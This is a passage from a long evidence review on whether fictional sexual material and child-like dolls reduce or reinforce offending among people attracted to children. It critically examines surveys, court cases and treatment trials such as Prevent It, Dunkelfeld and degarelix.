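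Offenders' own accounts suggest a much stronger pattern. Van de Vusse cites research in which 92% of men convicted over CSAM said they had begun with legal pornography, some of it featuring adults who looked very young. But nearly everyone who watches pornography begins with legal material, including most men who have never viewed CSAM. To show escalation, researchers would need to know how many men who start with legal pornography go on to illegal material, and whether fewer would do so if they had never started.

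Studies that follow people over time, such as Landripet and colleagues' study of adolescent boys, have found less evidence of escalation. Malamuth describes an older experiment in which men had access to violent sexual books and films for several weeks and were no more aroused by such material afterwards. A separate laboratory study did find that violent pornography led to more violent sexual fantasies, particularly in men already inclined to sexual aggression. Some men probably do escalate, but the evidence does not show that this is typical among pornography users.

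### From adult pornography to rarer interests

Malamuth argues that findings about violent adult pornography may extend to material depicting children, because in both cases the person shown has not consented. He cites a study of male undergraduates in which largely the same traits, including hostility, impersonal sex and antisocial tendencies, predicted a preference for either violent pornography or material depicting children. In a separate experiment, people who had seen photographs of adult women chosen for looking very young associated youth with sex more readily in a word-recognition task, but they did not become more accepting of sex with children.

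Such findings make it reasonable to ask the same questions about rarer interests, but the answers may differ. Most men who watch adult pornography can look for a willing adult partner, but a man attracted only to children has no lawful partner. An outlet might therefore matter more to him, either as a substitute or by keeping the attraction alive. Seto also concludes that learning does not explain paedophilia, so repeated exposure may be more likely to affect someone already attracted to children than to create the attraction.

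The risk factors also don't carry over directly to people attracted to children. Hostile masculinity measures hostility towards women, so it may be of little use in assessing a man who is attracted to children and wishes them well. The closest equivalents for him are probably weak control of sexual impulses, beliefs that excuse abuse and regular contact with children. Among people attracted to children, Chronos and Jahnke found these factors more often in those who had offended. But an outlet won't necessarily affect people with these risk factors in the way that violent pornography may affect hostile men.

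Small samples are also a reason not to apply this research directly to men attracted to children. Even with 2,972 students, the argument about high-risk heavy users depended on 17 men. Only about one man in a thousand is more attracted to children than to adults, so a general survey of the same size would include about three of them, too few to compare those who use an outlet with those who do not.

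The evidence applies even less well to a violent grievance. Pornography shows strangers, whereas the seventeen-year-old's chatbot plays a classmate he will see the next morning. No study of pornography has tested what happens when someone rehearses harm to a particular person he can easily reach.

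## What surveys and court cases show about fictional sexual material and child-like dolls

General surveys reach few people attracted to children, so researchers look for them in online forums, in court records and on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. Each source over-represents a particular kind of person, and most of the surveys questioned people only once, so the results are easy to misread.

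### Fictional material and willingness to offend

*Understanding the use of child-related sexual fantasy and fictional sexual materials* (Lievesley and Harper, 2026) reports two surveys of people attracted to children. In the first, more than half of the 265 participants fantasised about children daily or almost daily, and use of fictional material was also fairly common.

In the second survey, 733 participants reported how willing they would be to offend. Those who used fictional material depicting children reported more willingness, but the link disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for other factors. In that model, people who were more sexually satisfied reported less willingness, and people with more permissive attitudes to sex between adults and children reported more.

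One interpretation is a selection effect, in which people with permissive attitudes use more fiction and are more willing to offend, but the fiction does not affect their willingness. In that case, holding attitudes constant in the model is correct.

But opponents of outlets believe that fiction makes people's attitudes more permissive. If it does, and those attitudes lead to harm, holding attitudes constant hides that harm. Likewise, if fiction makes people more satisfied and therefore less willing to offend, as defenders argue, holding satisfaction constant hides a benefit. The result is therefore consistent with no effect, a hidden harm or a hidden benefit.

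The finding on satisfaction supports the argument from frustration, but it is not evidence for fiction in particular. The causation could also run the other way, since feeling close to offending may make a person unhappy with his sex life.

### Owners of child-like dolls

Harper and Lievesley (2022), in *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls*, report what they believe was the first study of people who own such dolls. They advertised an anonymous survey on forums for doll owners and on two peer-support forums for people attracted to children. Their final sample was 85 men who owned a child-like doll and 120 men who were attracted to children but did not own a doll. The table shows how many said they had committed each offence since turning 18, though not everyone answered every question.

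| Self-reported offence | Doll owners | Non-owners |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual contact with someone under 16 | 15 of 74 (20%) | 16 of 102 (16%) |
| Sex with someone who did not consent | 10 of 74 (14%) | 8 of 101 (8%) |
| Obtaining or viewing CSAM | 36 of 74 (49%) | 63 of 101 (62%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and Harper and Lievesley describe offending in the two groups as similar. The sample is so small, however, that the true rate of sexual contact among owners could be anywhere from about a third lower than among non-owners to more than twice as high. The question also covered a man's whole adult life. If he abused a child at 20 and bought a doll at 35, he counts as an owner who has offended, even though the doll could not have influenced the abuse.

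Harper and Lievesley also asked the men to imagine themselves in five scenarios of abuse, but only 79 completed this part. When asked whether they would do what the scenario described, owners averaged 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 and non-owners averaged 2.1. Owners also said the scenarios would arouse them less. But nobody has shown that scores on this questionnaire predict offending.

When Harper and Lievesley put all the measured traits into one model, the results were mixed. Owners were less preoccupied with sex, less antisocial and less aroused by the scenarios than non-owners, but they were more likely to treat other people as sexual objects and expected to enjoy the abuse more. The two unfavourable findings are weak because the model had 20 predictors and at most 79 men with complete answers. In the direct comparison, owners expected to enjoy the abuse less than non-owners did (2.4 against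 3.2, just short of significance), and the two groups barely differed in how much they objectified others.

The men's reasons for owning a doll did not match those that defenders of outlets usually give. Owners rated emotional uses, such as companionship, about as highly as sexual ones. When asked about other purposes, one of the 85 men mentioned preventing an offence. Among the non-owners, 79% said they would be interested in having a doll. Harper and Lievesley did not define "child-like", so some of the dolls may have resembled older teenagers. Five of the owners said they were attracted only to adults.

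Some owners say that dolls help them. *Child-like sex dolls* (Desbuleux and Fuss, 2024) reviews a survey in which users attracted to children reported less compulsive sexual behaviour since they began using dolls, and some reported less sexual interest in real children. In another study, researchers questioned users affected by a ban, most of them in Germany. Few had given up their dolls, but a minority said that their risk of offending had risen because they had lost an outlet.

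These accounts fit Substitution, but owners who want dolls to stay legal have a reason to give them, and people whose urges grew stronger may have left the forums or avoided the survey. Some offenders make the same claim about CSAM, which certainly harms children. *Self reported desistance and help seeking approaches of child sexual offenders* (2025), an Australian Institute of Criminology analysis of posts on a dark web forum, found undetected offenders who said they used it to avoid committing contact offences. They may be sincere, but neither they nor doll owners can know what they would have done otherwise.

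### A worked example from a dark web forum

The most striking figures in favour of fictional material come from a conference poster, *Not all Child Sexual Exploitation Material (CSEM) users are the same* (Samithamby, Quinten and Babchishin, 2025), which analysed a survey of a dark web forum for people attracted to children. It compared 1,196 people who said they viewed only fictional material with 1,807 "mixed" users, who viewed both fictional material and CSAM recording real children. The fictional category included AI-generated material, some of which may have involved real children.

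Babchishin, Quinten and colleagues (2025) appear to describe the same survey in *Preventing child sexual abuse material offending*. Of the 4,454 respondents, they kept the 3,143 who passed checks for honesty, attention and consistency.

| What users reported | Fictional-only | Mixed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline sexual contact with a child | 6 (0.5%) | 141 (7.8%) | 15.6 |
| Flirting or sexual conversation with a real child | 9 (0.8%) | 216 (12.0%) | 15.9 |
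| Arrest, charge or conviction for a sexual offence | 9 (0.8%) | 61 (3.4%) | 4.5 |
| Pressuring someone into sex | 33 (2.8%) | 95 (5.3%) | 1.9 |
| Flirting or sexual conversation with a fictional child | 460 (38.5%) | 704 (39.0%) | 1.0 |

Six of 1,196 is 0.5%, and 141 of 1,807 is 7.8%, so mixed users were almost 16 times as likely to report offline sexual contact with a child. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from about 7 to 35, because the 0.5% figure depends on only six people. Even so, the difference is much too large to be due to chance, and at least four explanations fit it.

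One argument for substitution assumes that, without fiction, the fictional-only users would have offended at the same rate as the mixed users. On that assumption, about 93 of them would have had sexual contact with a child, and fiction prevented 87 of those cases. But the mixed users had fiction too, and only 12 people in the survey viewed CSAM without also viewing fictional material, so there was no sizeable group without the outlet. To explain the gap, a defender has to say that fiction was enough for one group but not the other, which means the groups differed in some other way. It is also possible that viewing CSAM raised the mixed users' risk and that fiction lowered no one's.

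The same numbers could appear if fictional material reinforced dangerous urges. Suppose 1,000 people began with fictional material, it led 100 of them to CSAM, and ten of those 100 went on to abuse a child. A later survey would count the 100 as mixed users, with a contact offence rate of 10%, and the other 900 as fictional-only users with no offences. Fictional material would look safe because everyone it had led to CSAM would be counted in the other group.

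**Selection.** Suppose that neither kind of material affects contact offending, and that 15% of people with high-risk traits have abused a child, compared with 0.2% of everyone else. If half of the mixed users and 2% of the fictional-only users had those traits, 7.6% of the mixed users and 0.5% of the fictional-only users would report a contact offence, almost exactly what the survey found.

The two groups differed in ways that support this explanation. Mixed users were more likely to excuse abuse or law-breaking, to know someone who possessed CSAM, and to find children attractive. On a five-point scale of willingness to have sexual contact with a child, 24.5% of mixed users and 5.0% of fictional-only users chose the highest point. Mixed users also reported more willingness to force sex on an adult, and fiction about children is unlikely to have reduced that willingness in the fictional-only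 group.

Stated willingness does not explain the whole gap, however. If contact offending rose in proportion to the share of people who chose the highest point, mixed users would offend about five times as often, not 16 times. Other differences between the groups might explain the rest. In the wider forum survey, antisocial attitudes and access to children both predicted contact offending after the researchers controlled for attraction. But people's willingness and excuses may also result from what they viewed or did, so these answers cannot show that the differences came first.

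**Under-reporting.** If the two groups had offended at the same rate, 87 of 93 offenders in the fictional-only group would have had to hide their offences, while nobody in the mixed group did. That is unlikely, but if just six more fictional-only users had abused a child and denied it, the ratio would fall from 15.6 to 7.8. Offenders who hide their abuse would also tend to end up in the fictional-only group, because someone who denies abusing a child will probably deny viewing CSAM as well, and the survey would then count him as a fictional-only user.

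Selection probably explains much of the gap, because the survey grouped people by whether they had committed one crime and then compared how often they had committed another. The figures are still evidence against the idea that fiction soon leads most of its users to abuse a child. Samithamby and colleagues say only that exclusive use of fictional material "may be associated with" less contact offending, and suggest giving priority to mixed users in prevention. That advice does not depend on mixed use causing the risk, because mixed use can still identify people at higher risk.

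### Contact offending among people who use CSAM

Opponents of outlets often rely on studies of people who use CSAM. In *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online*, Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues analysed anonymous answers from 1,546 CSAM users on the dark web. Of these users, 42% said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing CSAM, and 10% said they did so weekly or nearly every time. More than half (58%) had feared that viewing it might lead them to sexual acts against someone.

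Among occasional viewers, 23% had sought contact with a child, compared with 61% of daily viewers. Frequent viewing might make people more likely to approach children, or people with stronger urges might both view more and approach children more. The words "after viewing" give the order of events but not the cause, because someone who would have approached a child anyway could also have done so after viewing.

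The 42% comes from a small fraction of the people the survey reached. Of the 108,330 people who opened it, 9,282 began answering and 4,044 finished. Insoll and colleagues then kept only CSAM users who had answered every question needed for the analysis. The survey was called "Help us to help you", and a separate one called "No need for help" was also available. People worried about approaching children may therefore have been more likely to take part, though others may have concealed what they had done.

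In the forum survey that Samithamby and colleagues analysed, only 12% of mixed users reported flirting or sexual conversation with a real child. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since "direct contact" is broader and may include attempts that got no reply. But survey results also differ on criminal charges. Lahtinen, Honkalampi and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Disparities Among Child Sexual Abuse Material Users*, analysed answers from 2,384 people who had sought CSAM on the dark web. 46% said they had been charged with a sexual offence against a child or an adult, compared with 3.4% of the mixed users on the forum. The surveys must have reached very different people, or many respondents must have answered carelessly or falsely, so neither percentage can be generalised to all CSAM users.

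Insoll and colleagues cite estimates ranging from 1% to 85% for the share of CSAM offenders who have also committed contact offences. Much of this range could come from how the offences were counted, since Seto and colleagues found a far higher share in offenders' own accounts than in official records.

The order of offences matters more for Reinforcement. *Temporal Order of Sexual Offending Is Risk-Relevant* (Babchishin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examined police files on 387 Canadian men with CSAM offences, followed for an average of 20 years after their first sexual crime. Of the 255 men whose first recorded sexual offence involved CSAM, 10 (about 4%) had a contact offence as their next recorded sexual offence, and 40 had a second CSAM offence. Another 35 men had first committed a contact offence and then a CSAM offence.

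Few of the men caught with CSAM were later recorded committing a contact offence. The study also cites a British one in which 3% of 584 men with only CSAM offences were convicted of a contact offence over about 13 years. If viewing recordings of real abuse seldom leads to a recorded assault, it is harder to believe that fiction usually does. But arrest, supervision and fear of prison may have stopped some of these men, so we cannot infer from the results what undetected users do next.

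*Understanding Variations Among Individuals With Child Sexual Exploitation Material Offences*, by Baskurt, O'Donaghy and Babchishin, compared 94 men who had committed both kinds of offence with 238 who had committed only CSAM offences, and combined the results with earlier research. The men with both had longer criminal records, less empathy and more previous violence. The difference in previous violence was the largest, at about 0.8 standard deviations. Impulsivity, substance use and access to victims did not distinguish the groups. Because a record of violence is a sign of general lawlessness, a selection effect is likely here too.

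### Doll cases in Australian courts

Court cases give a more worrying picture of doll ownership than Harper and Lievesley's survey. *Sexual offending with child-like sex dolls in Australia* (Richards, Miles and Elias, 2025) analysed 14 cases. Most of the offenders were men with no previous convictions who had a diagnosis of paedophilic disorder or other deviant sexual interests. Most also possessed CSAM. Some cases involved photographs of real children or contact abuse, so the claim that a doll has no victim did not hold in every case.

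Richards and colleagues acknowledge the concern that dolls could lead to contact abuse, but they found that most of the doll offenders were also committing CSAM offences. This does not show whether the doll or the CSAM offending came first. In a second analysis, Richards, Elias and Miles found that doll offenders resembled other CSAM offenders more than contact offenders.

Police often find a doll and other crimes together because one discovery leads to the other. In a case from Charles Sturt University's *Border seizures reveal hidden risks of child‑like sex dolls*, officers investigating a man over dolls found evidence of a serious and imminent threat, and a court sentenced him to seven years and five months in prison. According to the article, the dolls did not prove that he would commit a contact offence but were an early warning signal. A seized doll can be a good reason to investigate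 its owner even if having it did not make him more likely to offend.

*The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders*, an analysis of newspaper coverage, describes a man whose large collection was entirely computer-generated or drawn. He said he worried about its effect on him and could see himself going on to abuse children. His account deserves to be taken seriously, but he gave it after the police caught him, when an offender may want to blame the material.

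### How courts and forums mislead in opposite directions

Court cases overrepresent doll owners who commit other crimes, which can make dolls look much more dangerous than they are. Suppose there are 1,000 doll owners, of whom 100 also possess CSAM. If the police catch one in ten of those with CSAM and one in a hundred of the others, the courts will see ten owners with CSAM and nine without. More than half of the defendants will have CSAM, although only a tenth of all owners do. We can therefore infer very little about how many doll owners possess CSAM from the finding that most of the 14 Australian offenders did.

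Surveys on peer-support and doll forums probably make outlets look safer than they are, even if the answers are true, because of who responds. People in prison cannot take part, and those whose use has become uncontrolled may not want to. Critics of doll research have pointed out that those who do answer may want to change the law. One of the peer-support forums used by Harper and Lievesley had a link to a charity that wanted more research before governments legislated on dolls.

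Different forums have different biases, however. The dark web forum attracted people who were looking for CSAM or the company of people who use it, so it probably over-represents offenders. Its fictional-only users are unusual because they joined such a forum but said they did not view CSAM. Combining forum and court samples would not cancel out their biases, because nobody knows how large either bias is.

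Woodlock and colleagues note that research usually relies on offenders in prisons and clinics or on people who describe themselves as attracted to children but non-offending. These samples miss the thirty-year-old who writes stories and shows them to nobody, unless he joins a forum or seeks help. Samples of CSAM users also miss many of the people who abuse children. In *The Prevalence and Correlates of Child Sexual Offending Behaviours and Attitudes*, the three-country survey of 4,918 men, only 43% of the men who reported sexual contact with someone under 18 had also offended against children online.

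### What a cohort study would need

A study that followed people from before they started using an outlet could separate these explanations. Harper and Lievesley suggest recruiting people when they buy a doll, recording their characteristics then, and questioning them regularly afterwards, though they admit this would be difficult where such dolls are illegal. Starting with existing users would repeat the forum survey's problem, because anyone who had already moved on to CSAM would be in a different group.

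The study would also need a comparison group similar to the buyers in attractions, self-control, beliefs about abuse, access to children and past offences. Since 79% of the non-owners were interested in having a doll, researchers could compare buyers with people who wanted a doll but couldn't afford one. People who don't want an outlet would be a worse comparison, because their urges may be stronger or weaker than the buyers'.

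The researchers would have to ask both groups every month or so how often they used the outlet and why, as Lievesley and colleagues recommend. If the groups differed at the start and the gap stayed the same, selection would be the likely explanation. A fall in CSAM viewing or offending after people began to use the outlet would support Substitution, and a rise would support Reinforcement. But people may buy a doll during an especially bad month, and many would feel better later without it, so the comparison group would need to include people going through an equally bad month.

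To detect under-reporting, researchers could ask participants for permission to check their answers against police records. If outlet users concealed more recorded offences than the comparison group, the survey would make them look safer than they were. The researchers would also have to trace people who dropped out, because people who have been arrested or are ashamed of what they have done are more likely to stop answering.

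The hardest requirement to meet is sample size. If 2% of the comparison group committed a contact offence within five years and the outlet halved that figure, the study would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. CSAM viewing is much more common, so a smaller study could detect a change in it. If 40% of the comparison group viewed CSAM in a given year and the outlet reduced this to 30%, about 350 people in each group would be enough. A study of that size could show within a few years whether an outlet reduces CSAM viewing, but not whether it prevents contact offences.

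## Which treatments reduce risk without an outlet

The case for outlets depends partly on what other help exists. For a man attracted to children, fiction might be safer than struggling alone. If therapy or medication would reduce his risk further, a clinic should offer him that, and trials should compare outlets with those treatments. Clinicians have tried to change what arouses people, weaken their fantasies, lower their sex drive and teach them to manage their behaviour. Some of these treatments probably reduce reoffending among convicted men, though one large prison programme may have done harm. There is much less evidence on people the police have never caught.

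### Changing what arouses a person

Behaviour therapists in the 1960s and 1970s reasoned that if people acquire sexual preferences through conditioning, they can lose them the same way. In masturbatory reconditioning, a man pairs orgasm with thoughts of consenting adults so that those thoughts become more arousing. In satiation, he goes over the unwanted fantasy at length after orgasm, when he is hard to arouse, until it bores him. In covert sensitisation, he imagines starting to offend and then imagines something unpleasant, such as being sick or getting arrested.

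In satiation therapy, a man deliberately repeats his fantasy, as he might with a story or a doll. Therapists expect the repetition to weaken the fantasy because he starts after orgasm, whereas someone using an outlet usually repeats the fantasy until orgasm.

There is little good evidence that these methods work. Most reports describe a handful of patients, often with no comparison group. When Laws and Marshall reviewed masturbatory reconditioning in 1991, they found too little evidence that it worked, though they thought satiation more promising than some other versions. Researchers usually judged success by genital arousal in a laboratory, and a man who learns to control his response there may look cured while his interest stays the same.

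Müller and colleagues (2014) retested 43 men whose genital responses had earlier shown a sexual interest in children, and about half no longer showed it. Critics replied that this could be regression to the mean. Because any test has some random error, people selected for an extreme score tend to score less extremely when retested, even if they haven't changed. Stewart and Campbell (2025), in *The Vulnerability Typology*, describe attraction to children as generally stable and treatment as a way of managing it. Most current programmes are based on the same view.

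### Making fantasies less vivid

A therapist could also weaken particular fantasies without trying to change the attraction itself. Lievesley and colleagues report that in experiments by Ross Bartels and colleagues, people felt less positive about a fantasy when they moved their eyes from side to side while picturing it. The usual explanation is that both tasks use working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, so doing them together makes the image fainter. Therapists already use the same technique for traumatic memories.

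This exercise is close to the opposite of an outlet, because it interrupts a fantasy instead of elaborating it. A man could use it whenever an unwanted fantasy began, and it requires no sexual material. But Bartels and colleagues tested volunteers, who rated their fantasies straight afterwards, and nobody has shown that the effect lasts or changes behaviour. It would probably also depend on the person wanting to be rid of the fantasy. A seventeen-year-old frightened by his thoughts of killing a classmate might practise the exercise, but one who enjoys them would have little reason to.

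### The English prison programme

Prisons in England and Wales introduced the Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme in 1992. It used cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which tries to change behaviour by changing the thoughts and habits that lead to it. Groups of eight men met for about 180 hours in total. They learned to challenge thoughts that excused their offences, described what they had done in a way that matched the victim's statement, and did exercises to increase their empathy for victims.

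An early evaluation was mildly encouraging. Within two years, 4.6% of treated men and 8.1% of untreated men had a new conviction for a sexual or violent offence. For sexual offences alone, the figures were almost the same, at 2.6% and 2.8%.

*Impact evaluation of the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme* (Mews, Di Bella and Purver, 2017) compared 2,562 men who started the programme between 2000 and 2012 with 13,219 who did not. It matched treated and untreated men on 87 characteristics, such as criminal record. Over an average of 8.2 years, 10.0% of the treated men committed another sexual offence, compared with 8.0% of the matched men. For offences involving sexual images of children, the figures were 4.4% and 2.9%.

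A gap of two percentage points is about 50 extra reoffenders among the treated men. It could be a selection effect, because staff gave priority to men who showed signs of paedophilic or sadistic preferences. These preferences are among the best predictors of sexual reoffending, and the researchers had no direct measure of them. Mews and colleagues therefore calculated how strong a missing factor would have to be for the results to be compatible with treatment actually reducing reoffending by two points. After allowing for all 87 characteristics, the factor would have to more than double both a man's odds of entering treatment and his odds of reoffending. That is possible, but it would be a very strong factor to have missed.

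The study is therefore good evidence that the programme had little benefit, and weaker evidence that it did harm. The Prison Reform Trust's *PRT comment* (2017) warned against concluding that the courses had made a whole group of people more dangerous, since the great majority of treated men had no new sexual conviction. Probation officers may also have watched treated men more closely and so caught more of them reoffending.

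If the harm was real, nobody knows what caused it. Mews and colleagues could not tell whether the problem was bad design or poor delivery, but they suggested adding individual sessions and concentrating on factors known to predict reoffending. The empathy exercises and detailed accounts of offences did not address such factors, and the prison service later dropped them. They had seemed sensible because people naturally assume that a man who understands his victim's suffering will not offend again.

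### What happens when researchers pool the trials

Most other evaluations of treatment for convicted men have been more favourable. Gannon and colleagues (2019) pooled 70 studies of specialised programmes, covering about 55,000 people. Over roughly six years, 9.5% of people treated for sexual offences committed another, compared with 14.1% of untreated people, a fall of about a third. Programmes for general violence reduced violent reoffending by about a quarter, and those for domestic violence reduced it by about a third. Sexual offence programmes did better if they included arousal reconditioning, although the evidence for that technique on its own is weak. But those programmes may differ in other ways, such as having more highly trained staff.

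Few of these studies assigned people to treatment at random. Men who agree to therapy and finish it are probably more motivated to stop offending, so they might have reoffended less often than other men even without it. *Effectiveness of a web-based intervention for individuals who committed sexual offenses* (Fromberger, Schröder and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 21 meta-analyses that found an average odds ratio of 0.67. At that ratio, if 14 in 100 untreated men reoffended, about 10 in 100 treated men would. The effect was smaller in better studies, and smaller in institutions than in the community.

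Randomised trials have been less encouraging. Mews and colleagues describe a 2012 Cochrane review of randomised trials of psychological treatment for men, which found no difference in sexual reoffending. A larger review that found a benefit had only two studies in common with it and also included programmes for adolescents, who tend to respond better. For adult men, treatment probably reduces sexual reoffending by between nothing and a third, and the effect depends heavily on the programme.

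### Help for people who have not been caught

The best-known programme for people unknown to the police is the Prevention Project Dunkelfeld, which started in Berlin in 2005. "Dunkelfeld" ("dark field") is the German term for crime that never reaches the police. The project advertised confidential therapy to people attracted to children, whether or not they had offended, and gave them about a year of mainly cognitive behavioural treatment.

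Beier and colleagues (2015) compared more than 50 treated men with 22 on a waiting list. By the end, the treated men had fewer beliefs that excused abuse and better control over their sexual behaviour, while the men on the waiting list had not changed significantly. But five of the 25 men who had previously abused a child reported doing so again during the therapy period, and 29 of the 32 who had used CSAM reported still using it.

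Mokros and Banse (2019) reanalysed the results and found no significant difference in improvement between the two groups. Beier and colleagues had tested each group separately, which can mislead. Suppose the treated men improved by four points and the waiting men by three. The change could be statistically significant in the larger group but not in the smaller one, even though treatment added only one point. *A randomized controlled add-on trial of fluoxetine and cognitive behavioral therapy* also notes the criticism of the original statistics. With only 22 men on the waiting list, Beier's study could easily have missed a real benefit. It shows that people will come forward for confidential help, but it does not show that the help works.

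### Lowering sex drive with medication

Some drugs reduce sexual desire by lowering testosterone. Landgren and colleagues (2020) tested degarelix, a prostate cancer drug that does this within days, on 52 Swedish men with paedophilic disorder who had sought help. Half received injections of the drug and half a placebo. *Predictive Ability of the Sexual Child Molestation Risk Assessment (SChiMRA+)* (McMahan, Luke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial lasted ten weeks and that neither the men nor the staff knew who had received the drug.

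Landgren and colleagues scored each man's risk from 0 to 15, using factors such as sexual preoccupation, self-control, empathy and his own estimate of the danger. After two weeks, the average had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 with degarelix and from 7.8 to 6.6 with the placebo. The difference persisted at ten weeks and came mostly from weaker attraction and less preoccupation with sex. This is among the strongest results for any treatment of people attracted to children. But the score estimates risk and doesn't measure harm. Most men on degarelix also had reactions at the injection site, so many could probably guess that they had received it. Two men on the drug went into hospital with worsening suicidal thoughts.

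These men appeared to become safer when their urge weakened, not when they satisfied it, which also bears on the argument from frustration. This drug removes nearly all sexual desire, including any desire for adults, so many men would refuse it. Doctors also have to monitor its effects on mood, bones and the liver. The drug would suit a man who feels close to offending better than the thirty-year-old who writes stories and has lived safely for years.

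A milder option is fluoxetine, a common antidepressant that often lowers sex drive. The Swedish trial mentioned above, called PARACHUTES, tests it together with CBT in men who seek help for a sexual interest in children.

### Prevent It and other online programmes

Prevent It is an anonymous online CBT course from the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm. In the first trial, Lätth, Landgren and colleagues (*Effects of internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy*, 2022) recruited 160 people, mostly through dark web forums, who had viewed CSAM in the past week. They randomly assigned half to Prevent It, whose eight modules taught people to recognise risky situations, resist impulses and work towards other goals. The other half received a placebo course of the same length with the same therapists, which invited them to reflect on their behaviour but did not teach them how to change it.

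Viewing time fell more in the Prevent It group, but the extra effect was small (Cohen's d of 0.18, a measure much like Hedges's g). In both groups, about half of those who answered at the end or a month later reported no viewing in the past week, so the placebo course, contact with a therapist or the decision to seek help may have caused much of the reduction.

Even the small difference is uncertain. The Prevent It group started with an average of 6.7 hours of viewing a week and the placebo group with 4.8, so regression to the mean could account for some of the steeper fall. Only 46% of the Prevent It group and 63% of the placebo group reported their viewing at the end, and people who were still viewing CSAM may have been the most likely to drop out. Of those assigned to Prevent It, 29% never completed a module, compared with 5% of the placebo group.

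The placebo group reported more unwanted effects. One placebo exercise was to write a letter to a child seen in CSAM, much like the empathy work that English prisons dropped. The trial cannot show which part of the placebo caused the unwanted effects, but Lätth and colleagues advise caution about offering people like the participants only support and reflection.

McMahan's doctoral thesis, *Anonymous treatment for the prevention of child sexual abuse* (2026), describes two trials that each compared a revised nine-week version with a waiting list. Fromberger and colleagues tested a different German programme, @myTabu, on people under court supervision for sexual offences against children.

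| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent It | 160 people using CSAM | Placebo course | Slightly larger fall in viewing time (d = 0.18) |
| Prevent It 2.0, in English | 203 people worried about their urges | Waiting list | Much weaker urges (d = 1.01); 1.9 fewer hours a week viewing children for sexual purposes, including CSAM (d = 0.52) |
| Prevent It 2.0, in German, Swedish and Portuguese | 206 people worried about their urges | Waiting list | Similar reductions, clearest among the 158 German speakers |
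| @myTabu | 369 convicted people, 213 analysed | Placebo course on healthy living | No difference in risk score |

Prevent It 2.0 looks several times as effective as the original, but some of the difference probably comes from what each version was compared with. In the English-language trial, people on the waiting list had no treatment for thirteen weeks, according to the trial's registry entry on BiotechHunter, *Prevent It 2.0/GPP*. The programme's measured effect therefore included any benefit from a therapist's attention or from expecting to improve. In the first trial, the placebo group got those benefits too. The revised course may also be better, but only another placebo-controlled trial could separate the two explanations.

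The @myTabu programme had the most sobering result. The treated group's sexual interest in children fell slightly on one questionnaire, but the main score, which combined several risk factors, improved no more than in the comparison group, which received lessons on sleep and nutrition. Fromberger and colleagues conclude that the programme needs reworking before anyone introduces it.

The trial may have missed a benefit. The analysis covered about half as many people as planned, and most of them were at low or medium risk to begin with. Participants also knew that their supervision officers could read their answers to the main questionnaire, which gave them a reason to present themselves as safe from the start. Eleven people in the treated group and four in the placebo group reported a mental crisis, but these numbers are too small to show that the programme caused the crises.

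*Web-Based Initiatives to Prevent Sexual Offense Perpetration* found published evaluations for only two of four online programmes for people who had sexually offended. Troubled Desire, a self-help app available in seven languages, had none. Researchers have registered a trial of ReDirection, a self-guided course with no therapist, according to the clinical trial listing site TrialX.

### Matching help to the person

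Much of the difference between programmes may come from who receives them and what they work on. The most influential account of this is the risk-need-responsivity model, which the psychologists Don Andrews and James Bonta developed with colleagues. It has three principles:

- **Risk:** people at higher risk of offending should get more intensive help, and those at low risk should get little or none.
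- **Need:** treatment should work on the changeable factors that lead to offending, such as poor self-control or beliefs that excuse abuse.
- **Responsivity:** therapists should work in a way that suits the person's abilities, motivation and circumstances.

The English programme broke the first two principles. Until 2006 it accepted men regardless of their risk, although research was beginning to show that intensive treatment of low-risk men was useless or even harmful. Treatment may cut these men off from the jobs and relationships that help keep them from reoffending, or make them spend many hours with more dangerous men. The programme also included empathy exercises, although a lack of empathy does not reliably predict reoffending.

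Stewart and Campbell applied the model to 584 men who were attracted to children but reported no charges or convictions for abusing a child. They surveyed the men on factors such as impulsivity, loneliness, childhood adversity and beliefs about sex with children. They then sorted the men into three groups, using a statistical method that looks for clusters of similar people.

About 28% of the men had low vulnerability and functioned well in most respects. Another 46% had moderate vulnerability, with more loneliness and distress. The remaining 26% had high vulnerability. Their average scores for mental distress and sexual preoccupation were above the clinical cut-offs, and they tended to act rashly when upset. Stewart and Campbell suggest little or no treatment for the low-vulnerability group, skills training for the moderate group, and longer, more intensive therapy for the high group.

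The three groups reported about the same strength of attraction to children but differed in everything else, and an outlet for the attraction would do little about most of those differences. It would not teach a man to control his impulses, find friends or recover from childhood abuse. The survey did not follow the men over time, so it cannot show whether the highly vulnerable ones go on to offend more. A separate group of 25 men who had faced charges for abusing a child resembled the moderately vulnerable men, rather than the highly vulnerable ones, in impulsivity and sexual preoccupation.

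Other studies suggest that treatment should address ordinary problems. In *Child Sexual Abuse Material Users on the Darknet*, Lätth, Joleby and colleagues (2025) found that depression, signs of autism and ADHD were common among the 160 participants in the first Prevent It trial, and that people with more compulsive sexual behaviour spent more time viewing CSAM. In interviews that McMahan describes, 18 men from the trial said the pandemic had left them lonelier, with less structure to their days and more time online. Many linked this to stronger urges and more use of CSAM, and they coped by keeping busy and finding support. A man like the one who writes stories in private might reduce his risk more by getting a job, or one friend he can be honest with, than by changing anything about the stories.

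### Why people do not seek help

These treatments don't help people who never reach a therapist. Many fear exposure. Where therapists must report past abuse, a man who has offended risks prosecution if he discloses it. A man who has not offended may worry that a therapist won't believe him or will tell his family or employer. Science Norway's *Study*, on Agatha Chronos's doctoral research, reports that many people attracted to children want help but fear exposure and rejection.

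They may also be right to expect rejection. *Acceptance of a Web-Based Intervention in Individuals Who Committed Sexual Offenses* reports that therapists are often unwilling to treat people convicted of sexual offences, especially those with paedophilic disorder. In the @myTabu trial, courts had ordered therapy for 124 participants, but only 48 of them were receiving any outside the trial.

Anonymous online treatment removes some of these barriers. In the first Prevent It trial, only about a quarter of participants had ever had professional help with a sexual problem, although nearly two-thirds had a current psychiatric disorder. But the website recorded 5,504 visits, and the researchers assessed only 185 people. Some visitors were probably only curious, but others may have wanted help but distrusted the promise of anonymity.

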